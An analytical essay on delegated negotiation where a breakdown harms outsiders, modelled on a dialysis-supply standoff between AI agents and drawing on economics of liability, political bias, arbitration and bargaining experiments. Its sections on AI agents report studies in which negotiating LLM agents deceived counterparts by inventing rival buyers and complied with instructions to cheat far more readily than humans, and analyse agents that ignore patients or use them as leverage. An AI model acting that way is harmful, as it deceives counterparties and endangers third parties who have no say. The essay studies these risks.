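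The result is worse if the operator starts with only 100. The stoppage that gives the patients a claim also uses up 90 of that, leaving 10 to pay them. The agent therefore counts a total loss of 100 and accepts a risk of about 5.5%.

In Shavell's model, a party can spend x on care, and the probability p(x) of causing a loss L falls as x rises. The efficient amount of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under *strict liability*, a party is liable for all the harm it causes, careless or not. But a risk-neutral party with assets y below L can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It takes too little care, and if y is low enough it takes none. It may also take up activities that do more harm than good. In the dialysis talks, conceding early is a kind of care, since the operator gives up part of the price to lower the chance of a stoppage. Letting the talks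 run up to Friday with no spare stock is more like choosing a dangerous activity.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a party that takes due care owes nothing. Due care then removes the liability instead of only making it less likely, so even some parties that couldn't pay for the full loss take the efficient amount of care. Shavell (2005) modelled individuals rather than firms, but expected many of the conclusions to hold for firms too.

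A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it. Someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven tenths of the premium on losses they would otherwise never have to pay. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral party whose assets are below the possible loss buys no cover. A company can also deliberately widen the gap between its assets and the possible loss, for example by borrowing against those assets or moving the dangerous part of its business into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

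Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that under strict liability some risk-averse parties who couldn't pay damages in full spend more on care than some who could. A plausible reason is that losing a given sum is more frightening when it is everything one owns than when it is part of a fortune. The 3% above therefore applies to a risk-neutral operator, and a risk-averse one might stop sooner.

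The operator also has to tell its agent about the liability. If the agent's goals mention only the operator's lost income and transfer costs, it will accept a 6% risk, twice what the operator would choose. This could easily happen if the operator's lawyers estimate the damages and a different department writes the agent's instructions.

### Leaders who gain more than they risk

Governments have a similar problem with the people who bargain for them. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli study the case that Fearon set aside, in which leaders gain from a war while others suffer its losses. In their model, two countries know each other's strength and can pay each other to keep the peace. Even if they can also trust each other to keep an agreement, they may still go to war, because a leader's share of the gains may be larger than their share of what the country puts at risk.

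A war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, whoever wins. The winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. The leader controls a share a of the country's wealth and would get a share a′ of the spoils. Jackson and Morelli call the ratio

B = a′/a

the leader's *political bias*. A leader with a bias of 1 sees the same balance of gains and losses as the country as a whole. An autocrat who can keep most of the spoils has a bias above 1, and so might an elected leader who expects a war to help at the next election. A politician who would lose office after a defeat could have a bias below 1.

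Let m be the wealth of the leader's own country, n the wealth of the other country, and p the probability that the leader's country wins. The leader wants war if

B·p·G·n > [C + (1 − p)G]·m.

The left side is the average gain as the leader sees it, and the right side is the average loss. Only the ratio of the shares a and a′ matters, so a leader who controls a thousandth of the country's wealth makes the same decision as an equally biased leader who controls half of it. The same rule applies to the 1% manager.

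In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War takes 10 from each country (C is 0.1), and 40 then passes from the loser to the winner (G is 0.4). Each country's average gain is 20, half of the 40, and its average loss is 30, the 10 plus half of the 40, so war leaves it 10 worse off on average. A leader with bias B gives the gain B times as much weight, and so wants war if 20B is more than 30, or B is above 1.5.

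The other country can try to buy peace. If its own leader is unbiased, it will pay up to 10, which is what it would lose on average by fighting. The model assumes that leaders value a payment the same way they value spoils, so a payment of 1 is worth B to the biased leader. To be better than war, the payment must be at least

20 − 30/B.

A leader with a bias of 2 would settle for 5, and one with a bias of 3 for 10. A leader with a bias of 4 would want 12.5, but the other country would rather fight than pay that. So no payment prevents the war if the leader's bias is above 3.

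The general condition allows for bias on both sides. Let B₁ be the bias of the leader who wants war and B₂ that of the other leader, who does not. A payment can prevent the war if

C/G > (1 − p)(B₁B₂ − 1) / (1 + B₁·n/m).

When both leaders are unbiased, the right side is zero, so there is always a payment that both prefer to war. Jackson and Morelli suggest this may explain why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming democratic leaders tend to be less biased. Because the two biases multiply, a small bias in the leader of the country asked to pay also matters. If that leader has a bias of 1.2, the country will pay no more than 6, and the highest bias the other leader can have before peace can no longer be bought falls from 3 to about 2.1.

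This depends on the recipient keeping the peace once it has the money. If it can't commit to that, a larger payment can be worse than a smaller one. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 prevents a war but a payment of 10 doesn't. They suppose that the larger payment gives the recipient enough power to raise its chance of winning to three quarters, which makes attacking worthwhile.

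In the dialysis case, an agent with a bias of B counts D/B instead of D. With a bias of 3, it would count 30 of its company's 90 and accept a 15% risk of stopping deliveries.

Political bias measures only the transmission gap. If the war in the example also made a neutral neighbour lose 900, a leader who represented the country perfectly would still have a bias of 1. The two unbiased countries avoid war because each would lose 10 by fighting, not because of the neighbour's loss. A country can have an unbiased leader and still treat its neighbours as badly as the indifferent hospital operator treats its patients.

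Delegation can also run through more than one person. The hospital operator's board could give the contract to a manager with a bias of 2, who then gives it to an AI agent. An agent perfectly loyal to the manager would accept a 10.9% risk, while the board would have accepted at most 6%. So when a developer calls an agent loyal, it matters whose interests the developer means.

### Choosing a tough delegate on purpose

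Citizens who don't want a war may still deliberately choose a leader who does, because a biased leader can get more from the other country. In the example with equal countries, a leader with a bias of 2 gets a payment of 5 from an unbiased opponent, while an unbiased leader would get nothing. The same reasoning could lead a company to pick a negotiator who cares less about a breakdown than the company does.

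But both sides can reason this way. The table shows the average results for each country's citizens if each country can choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 2.

| | Country 2 chooses a bias of 1 | Country 2 chooses a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 chooses a bias of 1 | 0 for both | −5 for country 1, 5 for country 2 |
| Country 1 chooses a bias of 2 | 5 for country 1, −5 for country 2 | −10 for both (war) |

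Each country wants the biased leader if the other has an unbiased one, and the unbiased leader if the other has a biased one. Game theorists call this a *Hawk-Dove game*. Jackson and Morelli present it with a bias of 3 and a payment of 10. If one country chooses first and the other sees the choice, the first picks the toughest leader with whom the other will still make peace.

A biased leader can also be too tough for circumstances nobody foresaw. Jackson and Morelli change the example so that the winner takes either 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth, and the countries don't know which when they choose their leaders. A leader with a bias of 2 always settles, getting 5 if the spoils are small and 10 if they are large. A leader with a bias of 3 gets 10 if the spoils are small, but if they are large, the leader wants more than the other country will pay, and the countries go to war.

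Suppose the spoils have a 90% chance of being small. The leader with a bias of 3 brings country 1 an average of 8, and the one with a bias of 2 brings 5.5. Country 1 does better with the tougher leader, although that means a 10% chance of war. On these figures, it would accept up to a 20% chance of war. A neighbour that would suffer from the war gets no say in the choice of leader and none of the payments.

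Jackson and Morelli therefore conclude that payments and enforceable treaties, which prevent wars once the leaders are in place, can also indirectly cause wars by giving countries a reason to choose biased leaders.

A tough delegate helps only if the other side believes the delegate is tough. In the model, each country can observe the other's leader. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, tested delegation with people in an *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether or not they had chosen to use one, even though the delegate couldn't serve as a commitment. When responders delegated unobserved, their share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. So using a delegate can help or hurt, depending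 on the player's role and on what the other side expects of the delegate.

A principal can change how its AI agent bargains by changing a number in the prompt. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between large language models (LLMs), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product negotiated a supply contract with a seller who didn't. Each agent's prompt set how patient it should be, which could differ from how much its principal actually lost from delay. The stated patience explained 90% of the variation that the experiment produced in how the agents split the surplus. The best setting depended on the agent's role and the model.

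This is good evidence that a principal can shift the terms by giving its agent preferences that differ from the principal's own. It is weaker evidence about the danger of doing so. The agents knew each other's stated patience, as the countries know each other's leaders. A real company could announce that its agent is stubborn but secretly tell it to give way, so rivals would have reason to doubt the announcement. The agents also reached a deal in 98.9% of the negotiations, and nobody outside the deal could be hurt.

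The dialysis case shows what could happen with more at stake. Suppose each company tells its agent to treat a stoppage as a loss of 10 instead of 90, and each agent knows the other's instructions. If only one company did this, the other company's agent might yield at once and let it win. If both do it and neither agent yields at once, the contest of nerve from the previous section ends in breakdown 17.6% of the time, up from 3.1%. Counting a stoppage as a loss of 10, each agent still averages 4. But the companies really lose 90 in a stoppage, so each averages about −10, and the patients' average loss rises from 27.8 to about 159.

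### What an AI agent takes on from its principal

A principal can also create a transmission gap without acting strategically. The hospital operator told its agent to get a good price, without mentioning the patients or the money the operator would lose in a stoppage. A sensible agent might infer both, but one that treated a failed negotiation as simply the absence of a deal would have a critical risk of 60%.

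Tests of negotiating agents can build in the same omission. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) uses seven negotiation games, such as selling a car or dividing camping supplies, in which both users get zero if the agents run out of turns. This scoring is reasonable for a game about a used car. An agent that applied it to the dialysis talks would count the missed deal as the only loss if the talks failed.

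They mainly studied how a principal conveys what it wants. In 11,200 runs with eight models, they compared agents that had only a written description of their user's preferences with agents that could consult a simulated user during the talks. Having a user to consult raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average, but it also roughly doubled how often the agent misbehaved towards the other side, for example by inventing rival buyers. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the payout gain disappeared but the misbehaviour persisted. The user's interests were the same throughout, so t_D and t_E probably depend on how a principal communicates as well as on what it wants. But the games had no outsiders, so they leave open whether an agent with a user to consult would treat the patients better or worse.

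Principals may also find it convenient to leave some wishes unsaid. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decisions, and in many cases close to nothing. The economists suggested that people sometimes delegate to avoid taking direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. A principal who can choose among agents can get a selfish result without asking for it, by repeatedly hiring whoever shares the least.

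Like the patients, the recipient in these experiments has something to lose and no part in the decision. But nobody negotiates, and the recipient loses exactly what the principal keeps. In the dialysis talks, the patients may not lose anything, but their loss would be much larger than anything the operator could gain. The experiments are therefore evidence that concern for others can be lost when a principal delegates to an agent, but they don't show how much risk an agent would take.

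A principal may still face disapproval when it delegates to a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about two games in which one side divides money. In the first experiment, participants rated eleven ways of splitting £10 and earned a bonus for matching the most common answer. They judged the splits less appropriate overall when an LLM made them on someone's behalf than when a person did, though the most common answer didn't change. If a company expects this reaction, it has a reason to give outsiders' losses more weight. But the judgments were about small sums and an obvious victim, and the public might struggle to trace a missed dialysis session to one line in a prompt.

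#### Vague instructions to a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) directly studied what people ask of machines. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a machine. Some delegators specified which number the machine should report for each roll. Others picked a set of example reports to train it on, and a third group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

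Of the people who reported for themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to write explicit rules, about 50% of those who picked training examples, and only about 15% of those who set the dial. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were similar.

Most people who set the dial probably wouldn't have written "report a six when you roll a two", but the dial let them get the money without spelling out how. A hospital operator who tells its agent to "get a good price" can likewise benefit from a standoff without anyone having written that it's acceptable to risk patients' treatment. It's uncertain how far the result carries over. The participants gained a few cents by lying to an experimenter, and people might be more careful when patients could be harmed, or less careful because a standoff probably won't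 hurt anyone, whereas a false report is certainly a lie.

Vagueness seems to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines for more of it than humans. A fourth study replaced the dice with a tax on participants' earnings that went to the Red Cross, so cheating cost a third party money. In that study, principals wanted slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended AI agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%.

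In a separate study, principals chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Choosing an agent by its past reports is closer to how a company buys a negotiating system. A company that compares systems by the prices they got in past deals may select one that takes more risk with the patients, without having asked for that.

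#### An agent with nothing to fear

The larger difference was in how the agents responded. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. AI agents complied about 95% of the time in the dice task and about 60% in the tax task. Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to the moral costs that people, unlike machines, face when asked to be dishonest.

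A human negotiator can therefore make up for some of what a principal leaves out. If the operator gives the patients' loss no weight, but its negotiator privately gives it a weight of 0.05, that adds 45 to the counted loss and lowers the critical risk from 6% to about 4.1%. The negotiator might also fear being sacked or prosecuted if patients died. An AI agent doesn't lose a job or its freedom when the deliveries stop, and it counts the patients' loss only if its training or instructions make it do so.

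The AI agents in the study were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which all date from 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current models. Köbis and colleagues also point out that the dice and tax tasks lack social elements, such as the possibility of collusion. The agents also faced no opponent who might give way under pressure, and that possibility is the main reason to stand firm in a negotiation. The results are much stronger evidence about whether an agent will harm others when told to than about how long it would hold out in a dispute.

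Köbis and colleagues also tried adding reminders and prohibitions to the agents' instructions. A general statement that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the principal's own message. They considered this discouraging because someone has to write a separate ban for each task. For the dialysis talks, the operator would have to tell the agent not to put the patients' treatment at risk, but an operator that gives the patients no weight has little reason to do so.

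## When outsiders pay, intervene or are used as hostages

So far the patients have only waited to see whether the two agents would settle, but they have good reason to do more. If both agents ignore them, the patients lose 27.8 on average in the contest of nerve, although the agents are fighting over only 6. The patients could offer the hospital operator 6 to accept the manufacturer's price. The operator would then end up with 10, as much as it could get by winning, and the patients would still be 21.8 better off.

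### Paying the agents to settle

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people harmed by someone else's decision can sometimes bargain their way out of the harm. One of his examples was a neighbour's cattle trampling a farmer's crops. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows whether the cattle owner has to pay for the damage, the two neighbours will agree on whatever makes their combined production most valuable. According to a survey on FindLaw, this outcome is the same whichever of them the law favours.

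If the companies are free to stop deliveries, the patients pay them to settle. If the patients have a right to uninterrupted supplies, the companies need their permission to risk a stoppage, and the patients would charge at least 27.8. The companies wouldn't pay that, since the contest leaves them with 8 between them instead of 14. The agents settle in both cases, but the patients pay only when the companies are free to stop deliveries.

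A payment also has to be worth making, since the agents would settle without a stoppage about 97% of the time anyway. With a 3.1% chance of breakdown, paying 6 makes sense only if the patients would lose more than about 194 in a stoppage. If they would lose 100, they would do better not to pay.

Nieken and Schmitz (2020), in *Contracting Under Asymmetric Information and Externalities*, studied this problem with 320 students. One player could carry out a project that was equally likely to earn them 6 or cost them 10, and only that player knew which. A second player gained 14 or 24 from the project, depending on the version of the game, so it was always worth doing for the two together. Paying the first player 10 covers the possible loss and ensures that the project goes ahead. If the second player gains 24, this leaves them 14, compared with an average of 12 from paying nothing. If they gain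 14, it leaves only 4, which is less than the average of 7 from paying nothing.

In theory, then, the larger benefit should make agreement easier. It did, but many pairs still failed. When the project was costly and the benefit was 24, pairs carried it out 51% of the time if the second player made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and 69% of the time if the two could chat and bargain for three minutes. Both figures could have been 100%, and they rose to 61% and 81% in the last four of the eight rounds, so inexperience explains some of the failures. The externality was a benefit rather than a harm, but Nieken and Schmitz note that the theory is the same for both. Each player also dealt with only one other person, which is much easier than the patients' situation.

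Suppose there are 300 patients, each with 3 to lose. A payment of 6, split equally, would cost each of them 0.02 and spare each an average loss of about 0.09. But a patient can *free ride*, paying nothing and being just as safe if the others pay, and one who pays while the others don't has wasted the money. Someone would also have to tell the patients about a confidential negotiation and collect their money before Friday.

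The patients might then have no one to negotiate with. An AI agent instructed to get a good price from the manufacturer may have no way to receive an offer from anyone else, and no authority to accept one. If the patients pay the operator directly, the money helps only if the operator's agent is informed of the payment and takes it into account.

Paying could also make the next negotiation more dangerous. Two companies that settle at once have 14 to share. If the patients pay 6 whenever a standoff begins, the companies have 20 to share and a reason to start a standoff at every renewal. They would also want the standoff to look dangerous, because patients who believed there was a 10% chance of a stoppage would pay up to 90. Much depends on which side holds the legal right, because patients with an enforceable right to their supplies don't have to pay companies that create a risk in order to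 be paid to remove it.

### What a rescue does to the agents' caution

Patients who can't pay may still get help. Suppose that when deliveries stop, a health ministry tries to restart them before anyone misses a session, and succeeds half the time. When it succeeds, each company ends up with 4, as if it had yielded. A *disaster* is a breakdown that the ministry fails to fix in time.

Disasters fall only from 3.1% to 3.0%. They would fall by half, to about 1.5%, if the agents bargained as before, but the agents now have less to fear from a breakdown. Half the time it leaves each of them 94 worse off than yielding would, and the other half no worse off, so the average loss is 47. The contest-of-nerve formula then gives a breakdown probability of 6/(6 + 2 × 47), or 6%, up from 3.1%. Half of these breakdowns become disasters.

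The patients' average loss falls from 27.8 to 27, but the ministry has to handle nearly twice as many emergencies. The danger per hour is the same, but the agents yield half as fast. With a danger of 1% per hour, the average contest lasts about six hours instead of three.

If the ministry averts a share r of breakdowns, the probability of a disaster is

(1 − r)v / (v + 2(1 − r)d).

When d is much larger than v, as it is here, the two factors of (1 − r) almost cancel, and the rescue achieves very little.

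That result depends heavily on what the rescue leaves the companies with. The ministry might impose a price halfway between the two sides' demands, which would give each company 7. This is 3 more than an agent gets by yielding, so each agent has even more reason to wait. The probability of disaster is then exactly what it would be without a ministry, for any success rate up to about 97%. Above that, neither agent ever yields, and every standoff goes to the ministry.

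The ministry could instead help only the patients, for example by flying in fluid from abroad, while each company still loses its 90. The agents would then be as cautious as before, so a rescue that works half the time would halve the number of disasters.

| Share of breakdowns averted | Breakdowns if a rescued company gets 4 | Disasters if it gets 4 | Disasters if it gets 7 | Disasters if it still loses 90 |
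|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 24.2% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 76.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.03% |

A rescue also helps more if the agents don't expect it, though a ministry can surprise them only a limited number of times, or if they have little to lose. When agents have no loss of their own, a ministry that succeeds half the time and leaves them with 4 reduces disasters from 43% to 30%, because those agents had less caution to give up.

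All these figures come from the symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents correctly predict the rescue. If one agent is sure to yield at once, bargaining does not break down, with or without a ministry.

### Outsiders as hostages

Suppose the hospital's agent counts the patients' loss in full and the manufacturer's agent ignores it. The hospital's agent will yield once the risk exceeds 0.6%, while the manufacturer's agent will tolerate up to 6%. The manufacturer's agent can therefore let the risk rise to 2% and wait. At that risk, standing firm is worth 8 on average to the manufacturer's agent but −10 to the hospital's agent, which gets 4 by yielding.

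In the game from Ellsberg's blackmail lecture, the victim of the threat decides whether to comply. Here the agent decides but the patients are in danger, so the threat works only because the agent cares about them. An agent that ignored the patients would give in only to a risk above 6%, and a threatener that also ignored them would not raise the risk that high.

The patients may be safer as a result, since the threatener needs to create only a tenth of the risk. But the operator is worse off because it keeps paying the higher price. An operator that expects this may prefer an agent that ignores the patients, or appears to, for the same reason that citizens may choose a leader who is tougher than they are. If both companies use agents that really ignore the patients, the danger to them rises again.

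The manufacturer could also increase its leverage by putting more patients at risk. It could refuse to let the hospital build up spare stock, or have the contract run out just before a long holiday. If the manufacturer's agent is indifferent to the patients' losses, it gives up nothing by doing this. If the patients stood to lose 1,800 instead of 900, the hospital's agent would yield to any risk above about 0.3%.

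The argument fails if both agents take harm to the patients into account. The manufacturer's agent would then have to create a risk above 0.6% to get its way, which is more than it would be willing to accept.

It also fails if the hospital's agent reliably ignores threats. Suppose the agent never yields to a risk that the other side has created on purpose, and the manufacturer's agent knows this. Creating a 2% risk would then cost the manufacturer's agent about 1.9 on average and win it nothing. The hard part is keeping to the policy. If the manufacturer's agent makes the threat anyway, the hospital's agent has to accept an average loss of 18 to the patients, which is exactly what an agent that cares about them doesn't want to do. It also has to tell a deliberate delay from a late truck. (Surrogate goals, another proposal, would give opponents something harmless to threaten instead.)

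Even when only one agent cares about outsiders, the argument assumes either that the indifferent agent can set the risk first or that both expect the caring agent to back down. In the contest of nerve where agents yield at random, the caring agent usually wins, so caring isn't a weakness in every model.

### Strikes in essential services

Legislators have worried about a similar problem with strikes. A firefighters' strike puts pressure on a city through residents whose houses might burn down, though the firefighters may care about those residents too. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) describes how American states in the 1960s wanted to let public employees bargain but also to protect the public from strikes. New York banned public-sector strikes in 1967, but nearly forty took place in the next two years. In 1974 the state required *interest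 arbitration* for police and firefighters, in which a neutral panel decides the terms of the new contract if the two sides can't agree.

In the United States, the Railway Labor Act of 1926 governs labor disputes at railways and airlines. The parties must first negotiate and try mediation. If a dispute still threatens to deprive part of the country of essential transport, the President can create an emergency board to investigate it and recommend terms (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Either side may reject the recommendations. Once the final cooling-off period ends, the unions may strike and the railways may lock workers out, unless Congress intervenes.

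In 2022, Congress imposed contracts on the freight railways and their unions, which had been negotiating since November 2019. In August, an emergency board recommended raising wages by 24% over the five-year contract, among other changes. Its report became the basis for tentative agreements with all the unions, but the members of some unions voted theirs down. *Public Law 117-216* (U.S. Congress, 2022) made every unratified agreement binding, including those that members had rejected. Legislators cited the national interest in uninterrupted transport, including for health and defence. The House passed the measure on 30 November and the Senate on 1 December, and the President signed it on 2 December.

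This rescue imposed terms that the railways had already accepted and some unions had voted down, so it left the railways no worse off than settling would have. A railway that expects such a rescue has little reason to improve its offer after a failed vote. The railways may have reasoned that way in 2022, but we can't tell from one dispute whether they did.

They had some reason to expect help from Congress. *Congress Has Intervened 18 Times in Railroad Labor Negotiations*, a fact sheet from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, covers interventions ranging from extending the status quo to binding arbitration. But neither side could be sure that Congress would act, or how. In one 1986 dispute, Congress began by extending the final cooling-off period. In the freight dispute that ended in April 2012, the parties extended it themselves several times and reached a deal without Congress,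 a strike or a lockout, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). For future disputes, the Congressional Research Service's *The Railway Labor Act and Congressional Action* lists both a longer cooling-off period and imposed terms among the options. A longer cooling-off period only postpones the risk of a strike or lockout, so it should give a side that expects favorable terms less reason to hold out than imposed terms would.

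### Does the prospect of arbitration discourage concessions?

Critics of arbitration worry mainly about two effects. The *chilling effect* occurs when an arbitrator is likely to split the difference, because each side then does better by sticking to an extreme demand. The *narcotic effect* occurs when parties come to depend on arbitration after using it once. In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed *final-offer arbitration* as a remedy for both. The arbitrator has to pick one side's last offer unchanged, so each side should want to make a reasonable one.

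Laboratory experiments mostly support the first worry. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money, and drew the arbitrators' awards from the same distribution under each system. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and a failure to agree left both sides with nothing. Final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Conventional arbitration also led to fewer disputes when the awards were harder to predict, so some doubt about what a rescuer will do may help keep bargainers cautious.

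In a similar experiment, *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos, 2005) found disputes in about 10% of negotiations without arbitration and in a third of those with conventional arbitration. Final-offer arbitration raised the rate only slightly, which fits Stevens's idea better. But *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) again found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration. The experiments therefore agree much more on whether arbitration discourages settlement than on which form discourages it least.

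Real contracts show a similar pattern. *Interest Arbitration Impasse Rates* (Ricketson, 2013), a student's review of the research, describes a study by Champlin and Bognanno of Minnesota from 1973 to 1980. In that study, 30% of negotiations ended in arbitration where it was the last step, while only 9% reached an impasse where employees could strike. The state reserved compulsory arbitration for essential workers, so differences between the two groups' jobs could explain part of the gap.

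Currie and McConnell (1992), in *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes*, had broader data: 1,005 state and local government contracts from 1971 to 1986, covering eight occupations in 40 states. Under compulsory arbitration, an arbitrator decided just under 30% of contracts, but the strike rate was 5 to 13 percentage points lower than where employees had the right to strike, after allowing for differences such as occupation and, in most of the estimates, state. Currie and McConnell thought a typical strike cost so much more than an arbitration hearing that the number of strikes mattered far more for policy than the number of hearings. They warned that states may change their laws because of recent strikes, which could bias the estimates.

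This result is much better for the public than the rescue calculation would suggest for a ministry that succeeds half the time, probably because compulsory arbitration almost always produces a contract, which puts it nearer the bottom row of the table. About two thirds of these negotiations also ended without any dispute, although the calculation implies that agents who can rely on a rescue should hardly ever settle by themselves. Real bargainers evidently have other reasons to settle, such as the cost of a hearing or the chance of a bad award.

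Occasional intervention by politicians has a worse record. Where employers had no duty to bargain and the law provided no way to resolve disputes, more than 13% of contracts led to a strike, and legislators imposed the terms in more than one case in nine. Under compulsory arbitration, legislators did so only once in the sample. The high strike rate may have caused the interventions rather than the reverse, so we can't conclude from these figures that expecting a politician's help made anyone stubborn.

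Arbitration might also cost taxpayers more. *Collective Bargaining in the Public Sector* (Currie and McConnell, 1991), an earlier study of Canadian public-sector contracts, found lower dispute costs but higher wages under compulsory arbitration. But in New York, Kochan and colleagues found that arbitrators awarded about the same wage increases as the parties negotiated for themselves.

#### Effects that fade

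New York also provides the longest-running evidence on how parties bargain when they know that someone will step in. Kochan and colleagues report that when arbitration replaced non-binding recommendations in 1974, the probability that the parties declared an impasse rose by 16%, but the probability that they then settled in mediation rose by 13% to 18%.

Police and firefighter negotiations relied less on arbitrators over the following decades. In the first three years, 57% of firefighter negotiations and 74% of police negotiations reached an impasse, and arbitrators decided 26% and 31% of the contracts. Between 1995 and 2007, impasses fell to about 28% and 40%, and the share of contracts decided by arbitrators fell to 7% and 9%. No police or firefighter unit staged a full strike in over thirty years, while the state's teachers, whose strikes were also illegal, held 33 between 1977 and 2007.

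The later percentages are partly estimates, because no one recorded how many units negotiated each year and a flood destroyed the records for much of the period in between. Another New York rule may also have helped to prevent strikes, because it keeps an expired contract in force until there is a new one, unless the union strikes. Some cities have continued to rely on arbitration. Buffalo, for example, has needed it for nearly every police and firefighter contract since 1995.

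Researchers have disagreed about whether such habits amount to a narcotic effect. Kochan and Baderschneider found that impasse rates among New York's police and firefighters climbed from 41% in the first round of bargaining after 1967 to 65% in the fifth. Butler and Ehrenberg used the same data in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures* (1981) and found that an impasse made another one more likely only in the early years, and less likely later on. Kochan and Baderschneider replied that this analysis left out the units that always or never reached an impasse, and Buffalo was one that always did. Ricketson reports that Chelius and Extejt later reanalyzed the New York data and found a narcotic effect in the first three years and none after that. They found no such effect in Iowa, Indiana or Pennsylvania.

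## What people do when a failed deal hurts a third party

In the dialysis example, a negotiator with a conscience gave the patients' loss a weight of 0.05, but that figure was invented. Experiments by economists give some idea of how much weight people give a bystander's interests when nobody requires them to. The experiments involve small sums, and most of the participants are students.

### Rejecting an offer in front of a bystander

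Many of these experiments build on the ultimatum game, where a responder who rejects the proposer's split leaves both with nothing. In a $10 version that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in the United States, responders rejected 28% of positive offers and at least half of the offers that gave them 30% of the money or less. Responders who cared only about money would have accepted any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would have offered almost nothing.

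A rejection is a small bargaining failure, since the responder gives up money so that the proposer gets nothing either. Adding a third player who has no say but is affected by the result lets the experimenter see whether the responder considers that player too.

Werner Güth and Eric van Damme published an early experiment on this question in 1998, which *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) describes. A proposer divided 120 points among three players, and one of the other two, the responder, could accept or reject the division. If the responder rejected it, all three got nothing. Proposers shared most of the points between themselves and the responder and gave the third player very little. Responders who could see the whole division almost never rejected it, and Güth and van Damme found no rejection they could attribute to the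 third player's low share.

This suggests that the responders wouldn't give up their own points to punish a proposer for treating someone else badly. It doesn't prove that they were indifferent, because a rejection would have left the third player with even less. The situation is also closer to the two companies agreeing on a cheaper dialysis fluid that harms patients than to their failing to reach a deal.

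### Changing what a rejection does to the bystander

Kagel and Wolfe varied what a bystander received after a rejection. A proposer suggested how to divide $15 among three people, and a random draw decided which of the other two would be the responder and which the bystander. The proposer didn't know the result of the draw, and so couldn't win the responder over at the bystander's expense. If the responder rejected the offer, the bystander received $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session, and the other two got nothing. The 117 participants, 78 of whom were possible responders, played ten rounds and were paid for one picked at random.

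| Bystander's payment after a rejection | Decisions | Share rejected | Share rejected when the offer was about $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 200 | 21% | 47% (7 of 15) |
| $1 | 100 | 15% | 21% (3 of 14) |
| $3 | 180 | 18% | 23% (7 of 31) |
| $12 | 200 | 22% | 28% (15 of 53) |

The payment to the bystander made little difference overall. The size of the offer mattered far more. Responders rejected 80% of offers below $2.50 and only 12% of the rest. The last column weakly suggests that people rejected less often when the bystander would get something, but few offers in the $0 session were below $2.50. A real effect would also probably have grown with the payment, and this one didn't.

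These results were a problem for two theories of fairness that were new at the time. In the theory of Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser degree, earning more. With three players, someone who earns x and is behind the others has a utility of

x − (α/2) × (the sum of the gaps),

where α measures how much they mind being behind. Suppose the proposer keeps $9 and offers $3 to each of the others. The responder is then $6 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 3 − 3α. If a rejection leaves everyone with nothing, it is worth 0, and a responder with an α above 1 will reject. But if the bystander gets $12, a rejection leaves the responder $12 behind and is worth −6α. Accepting is then better whatever the value of α. Responders nevertheless rejected more than a quarter of such offers.

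The other theory, by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, fared worse. It assumes that people compare their own share of the total with an equal share, and predicts that no one will reject a positive offer if the bystander gets any payment.

Someone who wanted the bystander to do well should have rejected more often as the payment rose. With a $3 offer and a $12 payment, a rejection costs the responder $3 and leaves the bystander $9 better off. An envious responder should have rejected less often as the payment rose. The flat rejection rates could therefore mean that people ignored the bystander, or that generosity and envy roughly cancelled out.

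#### When the bystander loses money

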